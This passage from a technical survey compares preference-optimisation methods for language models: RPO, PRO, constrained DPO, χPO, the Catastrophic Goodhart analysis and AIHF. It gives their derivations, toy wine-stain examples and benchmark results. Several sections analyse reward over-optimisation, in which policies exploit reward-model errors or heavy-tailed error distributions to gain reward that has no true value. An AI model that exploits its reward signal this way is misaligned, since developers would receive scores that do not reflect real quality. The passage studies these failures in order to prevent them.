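Liu and colleagues tested RPO on the training recipes for two released chat models of about seven billion parameters each, Zephyr-7b-beta and Zephyr-7b-gemma, whose developers had used plain DPO. For Zephyr-7b-beta, preference training started from a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on about 200,000 dialogues and used UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts. Zephyr-7b-gemma started from Google's Gemma-7B and used a mixture of about 7,000 comparisons. The researchers kept the other settings the same for DPO and RPO.

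The log-probability of the preferred answers stayed notably higher with RPO, as intended. The table shows results from two tests of answer quality. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a version of GPT-4 compares them with its own answers, and the results shown are corrected for length.

| Model | MT-Bench, Mistral | AlpacaEval win rate (%), Mistral | MT-Bench, Gemma | AlpacaEval win rate (%), Gemma |
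|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5.09 | 7.19 | 7.27 | 8.35 |
| DPO | 7.28 | 21.15 | 7.69 | 15.36 |
| RPO | 7.38 | 23.28 | 7.92 | 15.51 |
| Released Zephyr | 7.20 | 13.20 | 7.72 | 14.78 |

RPO scored higher than DPO everywhere, but most of the improvement over the reference came from DPO. On the Mistral model, the paper's own DPO run beat the released DPO model by almost eight points on AlpacaEval, nearly four times RPO's lead over DPO, so differences of one or two points between single training runs are weak evidence. With GPT-4 as the judge, RPO's answers to held-out prompts beat DPO's 56% of the time for the Mistral model and 54% for the Gemma model. Each figure comes from 150 prompts, so its standard error is about four points.

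Meta added a similar term to DPO when training Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes it as a negative log-likelihood loss on the preferred answers, with a weight of 0.2, intended to stabilise training and stop those answers from losing probability. Meta also left formatting tokens out of the DPO loss because they occur in both the preferred and rejected answers, so the loss would push their probability up and down at once. The added log-likelihood loss was one part of a long pipeline, so Llama 3's overall performance does not measure its effect.

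### Restoring the missing regulariser

Guo, Li and Chen (2025) argue in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* that adding supervised signals to DPO may compromise the original aim of alignment. They trace DPO's fault to how it estimates its loss from a limited set of pairs.

Let $\mu$ be the distribution from which the compared answers come, and let $s(y)$ be the probability that $y$ beats another answer drawn from $\mu$, minus one half. Guo and colleagues show that the DPO loss, averaged over all possible pairs, has the same gradient as

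$$-\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\big[s(y)\log\pi(y)\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal B(\tfrac12)\,\|\,\mathcal B(\sigma(\hat r(y_1) - \hat r(y_2)))\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ is the implicit reward and $\mathcal B(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. The first term raises answers that tend to win and lowers those that tend to lose. The second is a regulariser that penalises differences in implicit reward and uses no verdicts. If $\mu$ covers every answer, it is zero only when the policy equals the reference.

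In practice, DPO evaluates the regulariser only on the pairs in the dataset. The regulariser then limits the gap between the two answers in each pair but no longer determines how probable either answer should be, which Guo and colleagues call likelihood underdetermination. Since computing the regulariser doesn't require preference labels, they extend it to answers that nobody has judged. Summing over all possible text is impossible, so they group the unjudged answers into one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the judged answers. For pairwise data, one version of the resulting method, PRO, is equivalent to DPO with an added tie between each judged answer and the hyper response.

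In the example with one comparison, c is the only unjudged answer. With $\beta = 0.5$ and half of the sampling weight on the judged answers, the PRO loss has a unique solution, which gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.835, 0.101 and 0.065. Hot water falls below its reference probability of 0.10, and the dry cleaner keeps some probability, unlike in RPO's solution.

The repair is less complete for real text because a language model spreads almost all its probability over answers that are not in the dataset. PRO holds their total probability fixed but leaves the policy free to move probability among them. Guo and colleagues reply that the fixed total stops any one answer's probability from growing without limit, and that nearly all of these answers start out extremely unlikely.

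On Pythia-6.9B, trained with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, DPO's answers grew much longer and its win rate fell, while PRO's length and win rate stayed steady. On Mistral-7B with UltraFeedback, the pairwise version of PRO reached a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 20.21%, against 18.36% for DPO, and scored 29.02 against 19.22 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. These are each method's best results over a range of $\beta$. The experiments did not include DPO with an SFT term, so they don't test the objection to it.

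### Requiring the preferred answer to be more likely

A policy can also stay too close to its reference. Write $\delta_\pi = \log\pi(y_w) - \log\pi(y_l)$ for a policy's log-odds of giving the preferred answer rather than the rejected one. The closed-form solution of the KL-penalised problem satisfies

$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{r(y_w) - r(y_l)}{\beta}.$$

If the reference policy favours the rejected answer strongly enough, the optimal policy will favour it too. In the political example from the InstructGPT section, the log-odds of the preferred, neutral reply rise only from −2.20 to −1.20.

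In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that DPO and KL-penalised RL share an objective only if $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is positive for every pair. Otherwise, they say, the RL solution prefers the rejected answer, while DPO keeps increasing $\delta_\pi$ without limit.

This overstates the difference between the methods. According to the paper's own appendix, DPO's algebra holds whatever the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$. If 73% of annotators prefer the neutral reply, as a reward gap of 1 implies, and the dataset records their verdicts in that proportion, DPO's optimum is also −1.20. The push towards infinity appears when each pair has a single verdict, whether or not the condition holds. The condition does identify pairs for which, under either method, regularisation towards the reference outweighs the annotators' preference.

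DPO can also stall before the policy prefers the right answer, because its loss depends on how much the log-probability gap between the two answers has changed from the reference model. If the preferred answer starts 46.7 nats less likely than the rejected one and $\beta = 0.1$, the pair's gradient weight falls from 0.5 to 0.009 by the time the policy gives both answers equal probability.

Yang and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B-Instruct violates their condition on 45.5% of the pairs in a version of UltraFeedback. This rate is less alarming than it sounds, because $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ compares the probabilities of two exact strings, and a longer string is usually less probable whatever its quality. The standard deviation of $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ across pairs was 46.69 nats, while the reward term averaged 0.20, so the condition fails for nearly every pair in which the preferred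 answer is the less probable string.

Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization, subtracts a margin from the gap inside the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\delta_\pi - \delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}) - m\big), \qquad m = \gamma\Big(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\Big).$$

The weight $\gamma$ comes from a bonus for $\delta_\pi$ in the RL objective. The bonus encourages the right ordering without requiring it. In the political example, $\gamma = 0.108$ gives a margin of 1.20 and makes the two replies equally likely. However, the formula gives absurdly large margins if applied literally to long answers. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have probability one half has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so any ordinary $\gamma$ gives a margin of around $10^{29}$ or more.

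A stricter version starts from an explicit constraint: maximise reward minus the KL penalty, subject to $\delta_\pi \ge \gamma$ for every pair, where $\gamma$ is now the smallest acceptable log-odds. It replaces $m$ with $\beta\Phi$, where

$$\Phi = \frac1\tau\log\big(1 + e^{\tau(\gamma - \delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})}\big)$$

is a smoothed version of the reference's shortfall and $\tau$ controls the smoothing. This avoids the huge margins. It also overshoots, because without a reward model it makes the cautious assumption that the reward gap is zero. If the political example requires log-odds of at least 0.1, the exact solution gives the neutral reply 52.5% of the time, but this loss, with little smoothing, aims for 75%. The loss contains no mechanism that enforces the constraint during training, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have yet to test this version experimentally.

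They tested the softer margin method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where its length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 26.57%, compared with 25.09% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user queries, it won 32.6% of comparisons and DPO won 28.9%. The gap was much larger when they first damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20% to 40% of the dataset. DPO then scored between 15.5% and 17.2% on AlpacaEval, and the margin method between 24.3% and 27.6%. On the undamaged model, simply preventing $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ from being negative did much worse than the margin method, scoring 23.9% against 34.0% with a newer GPT-4.1 judge.

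RPO's imitation term keeps the policy close to answers that the data support, while the margin helps it move away from a reference that ranks those answers wrongly. With a margin alone, the loss still depends only on the gap between two answers, so it doesn't determine how likely either should be.

### Preferred answers and expert answers

RPO's imitation term uses the same formula as training on demonstrations, but the preferred answer is only the better of two candidates. In the refusal experiments, both candidates came from the model being trained. UltraFeedback has four answers to each prompt, and researchers usually take the highest-scoring one as the preferred answer. If an annotator has to choose between two bad answers, such as hot water and petrol, the imitation term still makes the policy more likely to recommend hot water.

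The wine example shows how much a policy can gain from imitating winners. Suppose we draw pairs of answers from the SFT reference and annotators judge them as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Answers a, b and c then make up 52.0%, 41.1% and 6.8% of the winners. A policy that imitated the winners perfectly would have an expected reward of 0.726, compared with 0.675 for the reference, and would be almost identical to the KL-penalised solution at $\beta = 2$. It would still recommend hot water about one time in fifteen. Imitating winners is thus a mild form of preference optimisation. It can improve on the experts' average answer, but it is limited to the range of answers produced by the model that generated the pairs.

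Liu and colleagues' theory does not require the baseline to be the preferred answers. If the baseline were the expert's policy, the imitation term would be the SFT loss on demonstrations, and RPO would directly penalise the forward KL from the expert. However, the coverage assumption requires the comparisons to cover the baseline's answers as well as the competing policy's. Demonstrations would add the most where the expert's answers resemble nothing in the comparisons, but such answers can make $C$ infinite, and the guarantee then fails.

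## χPO: a penalty stronger than KL

RPO keeps the KL penalty behind DPO and adds an imitation term beside it. χPO, short for χ²-Preference Optimization (χ is the Greek letter chi), changes the penalty itself. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, a paper published at ICLR 2025, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that KL is too weak to prevent over-optimisation. (They are a different team from the developers of the one-shot method.)

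Huang and colleagues study the case in which a developer has comparisons between the reference policy's answers and cannot collect more. Over-optimisation could then occur because the comparisons contain too little information, or because the algorithm uses them poorly. They attribute it to the algorithm, because a more cautious penalty gets a provably better policy from the same data.

### What a rare answer costs

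The χ² divergence of a policy from its reference is

$$\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\Big)^2\Big] = \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big] - 1.$$

KL averages the logarithm of the policy-to-reference probability ratio over the policy's answers, whereas χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts one. Huang and colleagues also multiply χ² by one half. Without that factor, a policy that always gives one answer, whose reference probability is $p$, has a KL of $\log(1/p)$ and a χ² of $1/p - 1$.

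| The policy always gives | Reference probability | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, home treatment | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| c, hot water | 0.10 | 2.30 | 9 |
| d, petrol | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 9,999 |
| a still rarer answer | 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 999,999 |

Making the answer ten times rarer adds 2.3 nats to the KL, but it multiplies the χ² by about ten.

The steeper penalty matches the way reward errors grow. Let $e(y)$ be the amount by which the reward model overrates answer $y$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square size of this error over the reference's answers. More comparisons make $\varepsilon$ smaller, because they come from the reference. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how much more the reward model can overrate the new policy's answers than the reference's:

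$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[e] - \mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e] \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

Suppose the reward model is right about everything except petrol, which it scores at 3 when the true reward is 0. Petrol is so rare under the reference that $\varepsilon$ is only 0.03, so the reward model looks excellent. For a policy that always recommends petrol, the inequality bounds the error at $0.03 \times 100 = 3$, which is the actual error. At $\beta = 0.1$, the KL penalty on this policy is 0.92, so a KL-penalised optimiser accepts it for a gain of 3 that exists only in the reward model's scores.

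### The one-line change to DPO

DPO works because the KL-penalised solution lets a developer read the reward off the policy. The same step is available for other divergences. Write $z = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ and suppose the penalty is $\beta$ times the reference average of a convex function $f(z)$. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

$$r(y) = \beta f'(z) + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

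For KL, $f'(z)$ is $\log z$ plus a constant, which gives DPO. The method fails for half the χ² divergence, where $f'(z) = z - 1$. This slope is finite at $z = 0$, so the best policy can give some answers a probability of exactly zero, and the equation doesn't hold for those answers. In the wine example at $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under this penalty always gives answer a. Since b and c both have probability zero, we can't tell from the policy which of them is better.

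Huang and colleagues therefore keep the KL term and add half the χ² divergence to it. The logarithm keeps every probability above zero, and the slope becomes

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z.$$

χPO puts this link function where DPO has $\log z$:

$$\mathcal L_{\chi\text{PO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\Big[\beta\,\phi\Big(\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}\Big) - \beta\,\phi\Big(\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big)\Big]\Big)\Big].$$

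True rewards lie between $0$ and $R$, and the clip keeps the difference within $[-2R, 2R]$. Setting the KL weight to any positive fraction of the χ² weight gives the same theoretical guarantee.

For a single pair inside the clipping range, the gradient is

$$-\beta w\,\big((1+z_w)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_w) - (1+z_l)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big),$$

where $w$ is again the weight that shrinks as the policy learns the pair. At the start of training both ratios are 1, so χPO behaves like DPO with $\beta$ doubled. Once the winner has gained probability and the loser has lost some, the pull on the winner is stronger than the push on the loser, which is also the effect of RPO's imitation term. But if training has already pushed both answers far below their reference probabilities, both factors are close to 1, and the step is the same as DPO's.

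In the wine example at $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy under the combined penalty gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.593, 0.364 and 0.043, almost the same as the KL-penalised policy at $\beta = 1$. The two penalties differ much more on the petrol answer. When petrol has its mistaken score of 3 and $\beta = 0.1$, it gets more than 99.99% of the probability under KL alone, but only 0.2% under the combined penalty, where home treatment gets 95%. Raising $\beta$ to 0.167 makes the KL-penalised policy favour a over b as strongly as the combined-penalty policy does, but petrol still gets 97% of the probability, so the penalties differ in more than scale.

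The χPO penalty caps the probability ratio $z$. The average of $z$ over the reference's answers is 1, so at least one answer has a ratio of 1 or less. The rewards of any two answers differ by at most $R$, so their values of $\phi$ differ by at most $R/\beta$. Therefore, no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of $1 + R/\beta$. With $R = 3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the cap is 31. The corresponding limit for KL alone is $e^{R/\beta}$, or about $10^{13}$.

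### What the cap costs

The same cap applies to good answers, because a penalty based only on the reference's probabilities can't distinguish them from bad answers that are equally rare. Suppose d is a specialist stain remover that experts rarely mention, and the reward model is right that its reward is 3. At $\beta = 0.1$, the KL-penalised policy recommends d almost always, and its expected reward is close to 3. The combined penalty still limits d to 0.2% of the probability, so the expected reward is only 0.98. To let the policy recommend d half the time, the developer would have to lower $\beta$ to about 0.0004, which would also remove the protection against petrol.

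More comparisons that include the rare answer would resolve the uncertainty about it, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that collecting new feedback during training reduces over-optimisation. Their method is for developers who can't afford to collect more.

### A guarantee that needs only one policy covered

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO, like RPO, does nearly as well as any competing policy $\pi'$ that the data cover. Researchers call this condition on the data single-policy coverage, or single-policy concentrability. The measure of coverage here is $C = 1 + \chi^2(\pi'\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

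The idea of the proof is that the penalty outgrows the reward error. The χPO policy maximises its own estimated reward minus the combined penalty. The reward model can overrate this policy by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{\chi^2}$, relative to the reference, while the χ² part of the penalty costs it $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$. The first quantity minus the second is never more than $\varepsilon^2/2\beta$, however far the policy has moved. What remains depends only on the competitor. For a given reward model, the shortfall in true expected reward is at most

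$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi'\|\pi_{\text{ref}})} \;+\; \tfrac32\,\beta\,\chi^2(\pi'\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;+\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

A large $\beta$ raises the middle term, because the penalty keeps the policy from matching a distant competitor. A small $\beta$ raises the last term, the loss from over-optimisation. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$, as in the petrol case, and $\beta = 0.016$, the policy is, by the bound, within 0.09 of always giving answer a. With the KL penalty alone at the same $\beta$, the policy would almost always recommend petrol and fall short by 1.

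A KL penalty does not give this guarantee, because $\varepsilon\sqrt{\chi^2}$ can grow much faster than $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$. A developer needs data that cover every policy training might produce to be sure that a KL-penalised policy is not exploiting an error.

The full theorem adds the cost of learning from $n$ comparisons. With a well-chosen $\beta$, the shortfall is at most a constant times

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

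with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent and $V$ limits how far the implicit rewards of any two answers can differ. The factor $e^{2R}$ makes the bound about as weak in practice as RPO's. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the Bradley–Terry model. The best $\beta$ also depends on $C$, and they know of no way to choose it from the data. Without that knowledge, the guarantee still holds with $C^2$ in place of $C$. The assumption about $V$ applies to all answers, whereas clipping the loss controls only the compared ones.

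An example with four kinds of answer shows the difference between the methods. The reference gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have probability $1/(2n)$. Everything else is worth 0. The developer considers only two reward functions, each of which assigns the value 1 to a different rare answer. The probability that no comparison includes either rare answer is at least 6%. In that case, both reward functions fit the data equally well, and training may pick the wrong one.

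With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.05$, DPO's policy then gives the worthless rare answer 96% of the time. With the same wrong reward function, χPO's policy gives the safe answer 99.4% of the time and the worthless one 0.5%. As in the displacement experiments, DPO also lowers the probability of every answer that appears in the data, while χPO raises the probability of the safe answer.

A larger $\beta$ largely fixes DPO's problem here: at $\beta = 0.14$, DPO gives the safe answer 94% of the time. But a developer uses one $\beta$ for all prompts, and on a prompt where rewards differ only slightly, this value leaves the policy too close to the reference. Huang and colleagues add such a prompt and prove that DPO's shortfall shrinks no faster than $1/\log n$ in the number of comparisons $n$, whatever the $\beta$. The shortfall can be small, but to halve a quantity proportional to $1/\log n$, a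 developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a million. χPO's shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so the same developer would need only 4,000 to halve it.

The guarantee requires preferences that fit a reward function. If annotators can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably approach this goal with data that cover only that policy, however many comparisons the data contain. The data must also cover policies that do well against those that training might produce.

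### Testing χPO on summaries

The experiments compare χPO with DPO on summarising forum posts. Both methods started from the same one-billion-parameter Pythia model, already fine-tuned on demonstrations, and used the same learning rate and other shared settings. GPT-4o judged their summaries against a baseline. The table gives average win rates in per cent over three runs, with standard errors.

| Passes through the data | χPO, β = 0.05 | χPO, β = 0.005 | DPO, β = 0.05 | DPO, β = 0.005 |
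|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 38.0 ± 0.7 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At the usual setting for DPO, one pass with $\beta = 0.05$, χPO and DPO were indistinguishable. χPO is more tolerant of bad settings. DPO collapsed when training was long or $\beta$ was small, while χPO stayed within nine points of its best result. In a run of two passes, DPO peaked about halfway through the first and then declined, while χPO kept improving and then levelled off. χPO also stayed much closer to the reference in KL.

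Part of this difference comes from comparing the methods at equal $\beta$, since χPO's penalty is about twice as strong near the reference. But that can't explain the results at $\beta = 0.005$, where doubling $\beta$ would bring DPO only to 0.01. χPO at 0.005 also did far better than DPO after four passes at 0.05, ten times the $\beta$. The experiment used one small model on one task and compared χPO only with DPO, so it doesn't show whether χPO beats RPO. The preprint describes χPO as practical, but in the conference version Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) call it a "theoretical algorithm" and describe the experiments as preliminary.

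*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) later applied the same combined penalty to the case where developers have numerical ratings as well as comparisons. It derives the optimal policy and finds the same link function. Most developers still use KL, however, and according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many alternative regularisers were dropped by the next model in the same line of research.

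### The objection to adding an SFT loss

Huang and colleagues also argue that DPO with an SFT term, the approach behind RPO, does not in general provide single-policy coverage. The four-answer example shows why. By symmetry, the policies for the two reward functions give the safe answer the same probability. They also assign the same average log-probability to the reference's answers, so an imitation loss on those answers can't separate them. An imitation loss on the preferred answers can't separate them either, because neither rare answer is in the data. Training may therefore still choose the wrong reward function and produce the same policy as DPO.

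The argument depends on the step in RPO's derivation that swaps the maximum over policies with the minimum over reward models. The swap requires the set of reward models to be convex, meaning that it contains the average of any two members. Here the set has only two members, so their average is missing. If the average were included, it would give both rare answers a reward of 0.5 and would score better under RPO's objective than either original, because an optimal policy gains less from it. At $\beta = 0.05$, the resulting policy gives the safe answer 99.8% of the time.

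Despite this objection, Liu and colleagues' guarantee for RPO's original max–min problem holds for general sets of reward models, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. But it carries over to the loss that developers minimise only when the swap is valid. A set of neural networks of fixed size isn't convex, since the average of two networks' outputs is usually not the output of a third network of the same size. It is less clear whether this matters in practice, because the counterexample relies on two reward functions and an unlucky choice between them, and a large network may approximate the average quite well. χPO also relies on a demanding assumption about the limit $V$.

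### Heavy-tailed reward errors

χPO's theory assumes that rewards are bounded. A second argument against KL concerns reward models that occasionally make enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is now the true value of an answer and $X$ is the error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

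The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential, or formally if $e^{st}\,P(X>t) \to \infty$ for every $s > 0$. To exploit such a tail, choose a threshold $t$ and raise the probability of errors above it to $c/t$, leaving the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. Each of these errors is larger than $t$, so the average error rises by at least about $c$. The cost is approximately

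$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(X>t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, $\log(1/P(X>t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence approaches zero as $t$ increases. For example, if $P(X>t) = t^{-3}$ and $c = 10$, then at $t = 1{,}000$ the policy raises the probability of an error above $t$ from one in a billion to 1%, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats, and the gain in proxy reward is at least as large.

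Kwa and colleagues extend this construction to language models and prove that a policy can reach any proxy reward at any positive KL, however small. If the true value has a light tail, a KL that small leaves its average almost unchanged. The policy behaves like the original model nearly all the time, but occasionally gives an answer that gets an extremely high score from the reward model.

The trick fails when the tail is light. If $P(X>t) = e^{-t}$, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit. This result requires tails that thin out faster than an exponential, because with an exponential tail no optimal policy exists once $\beta$ is small. For example, if $V$ and $X$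 are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the optimal policy raises the average of each by $1/\beta$, so half of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in true value.

Independence matters as much as the tails. In one of their counterexamples, the reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad answers, and makes errors in both directions on middling ones. Choosing only answers with extremely high scores then selects middling answers that it overrates. (The paper gives their average true value in the limit as 0. It should be 1, the top of the middling range, but either way it stops rising.)

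The problem can also arise without KL regularisation. Suppose a developer keeps only answers that score above a threshold, then raises the threshold. If the error in the score is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the remaining answers end up no better than average.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. Scores for 16,000 passages written by Llama 2 7B Chat looked roughly normal, which indicates a light tail. For 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, while the larger one's were ambiguous. They then searched for the token sequences that the larger model scores most highly. Producing the best one they found 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 but add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, because the sequence is so improbable.

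These results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart was not a danger for these two models, although no search can cover all of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. They also don't explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the likely cause is dependence, meaning that the features that inflate a score also make answers worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't account for the success of RL from human feedback.

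They are cautious about how often the heavy-tailed failure would occur where it is possible, because the exploiting policies are one family among many that score well, and training may find others. They consider the failure likely when a developer holds KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller does. Under such a limit, once the proxy reward is large, making a policy's rare exploits more extreme raises the reward more than improving its ordinary answers does.

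Kwa and colleagues leave open whether another regulariser would help. A χ² penalty can help in some cases, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain in average error to the standard deviation of the error times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. In the example with $P(X>t) = t^{-3}$, the variance is finite, and the two policies with KL divergences of 0.15 and 0.0003 nats have χ² divergences of about 100,000 and 100 million. A χ² penalty would therefore block them. It would fail for even heavier tails, such as $t^{-1.5}$, where the variance is infinite and the χ² divergence also approaches zero.

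Bounding the reward is easy and removes the problem for both penalties, but some true rewards are themselves heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses if its developer clipped the reward.

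## AIHF: one reward learned from demonstrations and preferences

Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF) uses demonstrations to train the reward as well as the policy. The methods described so far use demonstrations, or a model fitted to them, to limit the damage from a faulty reward, whereas AIHF is meant to make the reward itself less faulty. Li and colleagues proposed it in 2024 and published it at ICLR in 2025 as *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment*.

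### Inferring a reward from behaviour

AIHF builds on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for a reward that would make an expert's behaviour the best, rather than looking for the best behaviour under a given reward as ordinary RL does. Many rewards fit, including a reward of zero for everything, so IRL needs a further assumption. A common one is that the expert gives each answer with probability proportional to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, which makes bad answers rare but possible. In the wine example with $\beta = 1$, the experts' frequencies of 45%, 45% and 10% then imply that home treatment and the dry cleaner have equal rewards, and that the reward for hot water is lower by $\log 4.5 \approx 1.50$.

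Researchers usually want the reward in order to train a policy with it. *RAIL* (2017) writes the two steps as one problem, with a cost function $c$ in place of the reward:

$$\min_\pi\,\max_c\;\; \mathbb E_\pi[c] - \mathbb E_{\pi_E}[c] - H(\pi).$$

The maximisation selects a cost that is high for the policy's behaviour and low for the expert's. The policy then changes to reduce that cost, while the entropy term $H(\pi)$ favours more varied behaviour. If the policy matches the expert exactly, the first two terms cancel for every cost function.

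Running IRL first and RL afterwards can be slow, as Ho and Ermon (2016) point out in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Their method, GAIL, trains the policy directly against a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an action came from the policy rather than the expert. In the training loop described in the survey *Imitation Learning* (2021), the policy acts, a gradient step makes the discriminator better at telling the policy's actions from the expert's, and an RL step makes them harder to distinguish. If the policy matches the expert exactly, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere and can no longer rank one action above another. GAIL therefore produces a policy that imitates the expert, but not a reward that a developer could refine with comparisons.

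### Earlier ways of joining the two kinds of data

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined demonstrations and comparisons in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They used recorded play to help train the policy, and asked people to compare clips during training. According to Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, leading IRL methods had failed on Atari even with near-optimal demonstrations, and learning from comparisons had required thousands of labels. Li and colleagues describe the typical gains over demonstrations or comparisons alone as substantial.

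In robotics, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues introduced DemPref in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019). DemPref models the reward as a weighted sum of features chosen in advance, such as a car's speed or its distance from the kerb. It first uses the demonstrations to form a probability distribution over the weights, favouring weights that make the demonstrations probable. It then chooses pairs of movements for a person to compare and uses each answer to narrow the distribution. A longer paper, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), explains that demonstrations come first because they give a broad but noisy picture of what the person wants, and comparisons can then settle specific points that the demonstrations leave ambiguous.

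In simulations, DemPref was significantly more efficient than a standard method that learned from chosen comparisons alone. People who tried it also preferred it to IRL and rated its robot as better at learning what they wanted. But the quality of a language model's answer can't be measured by a weighted sum of a few features, and asking people new questions throughout training is expensive. AIHF instead uses a neural reward model and a fixed set of comparisons.

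### The two-level problem

AIHF searches for a reward model that explains both datasets. Write $\pi_r$ for the best policy under reward $r$, with the usual KL penalty towards an initial policy $\pi_0$. For answers treated as single actions, the problem is

$$\max_r\;\; w\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log \pi_r(y|x)\big] + \mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

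$$\text{subject to}\quad \pi_r = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb E_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0).$$

The comparison term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry likelihood. The demonstration term is the SFT loss with its sign reversed, evaluated on the policy that the reward would produce. A reward model therefore scores well only if optimising it yields a policy that gives the experts' answers high probability. The weight $w$ determines how strongly the objective penalises forward KL from the experts, but it doesn't limit how large that KL can be.

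To improve the reward, training needs the gradient of the demonstration term. The closed-form solution gives $\log\pi_r(y) = \log\pi_0(y) + r(y)/\beta - \log Z$, and the gradient of $\log Z$ is the policy's average of $\nabla r$, divided by $\beta$. Therefore

$$\nabla\,\mathbb E_{\text{demo}}[\log\pi_r(y)] = \frac1\beta\Big(\mathbb E_{y\sim\text{demo}}[\nabla r(y)] - \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_r}[\nabla r(y)]\Big).$$

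Each step raises the reward of the experts' answers and lowers the reward of the policy's own. The two parts cancel when the policy reproduces the experts. (The main text of the paper omits the factor $1/\beta$, which $w$ can absorb.)

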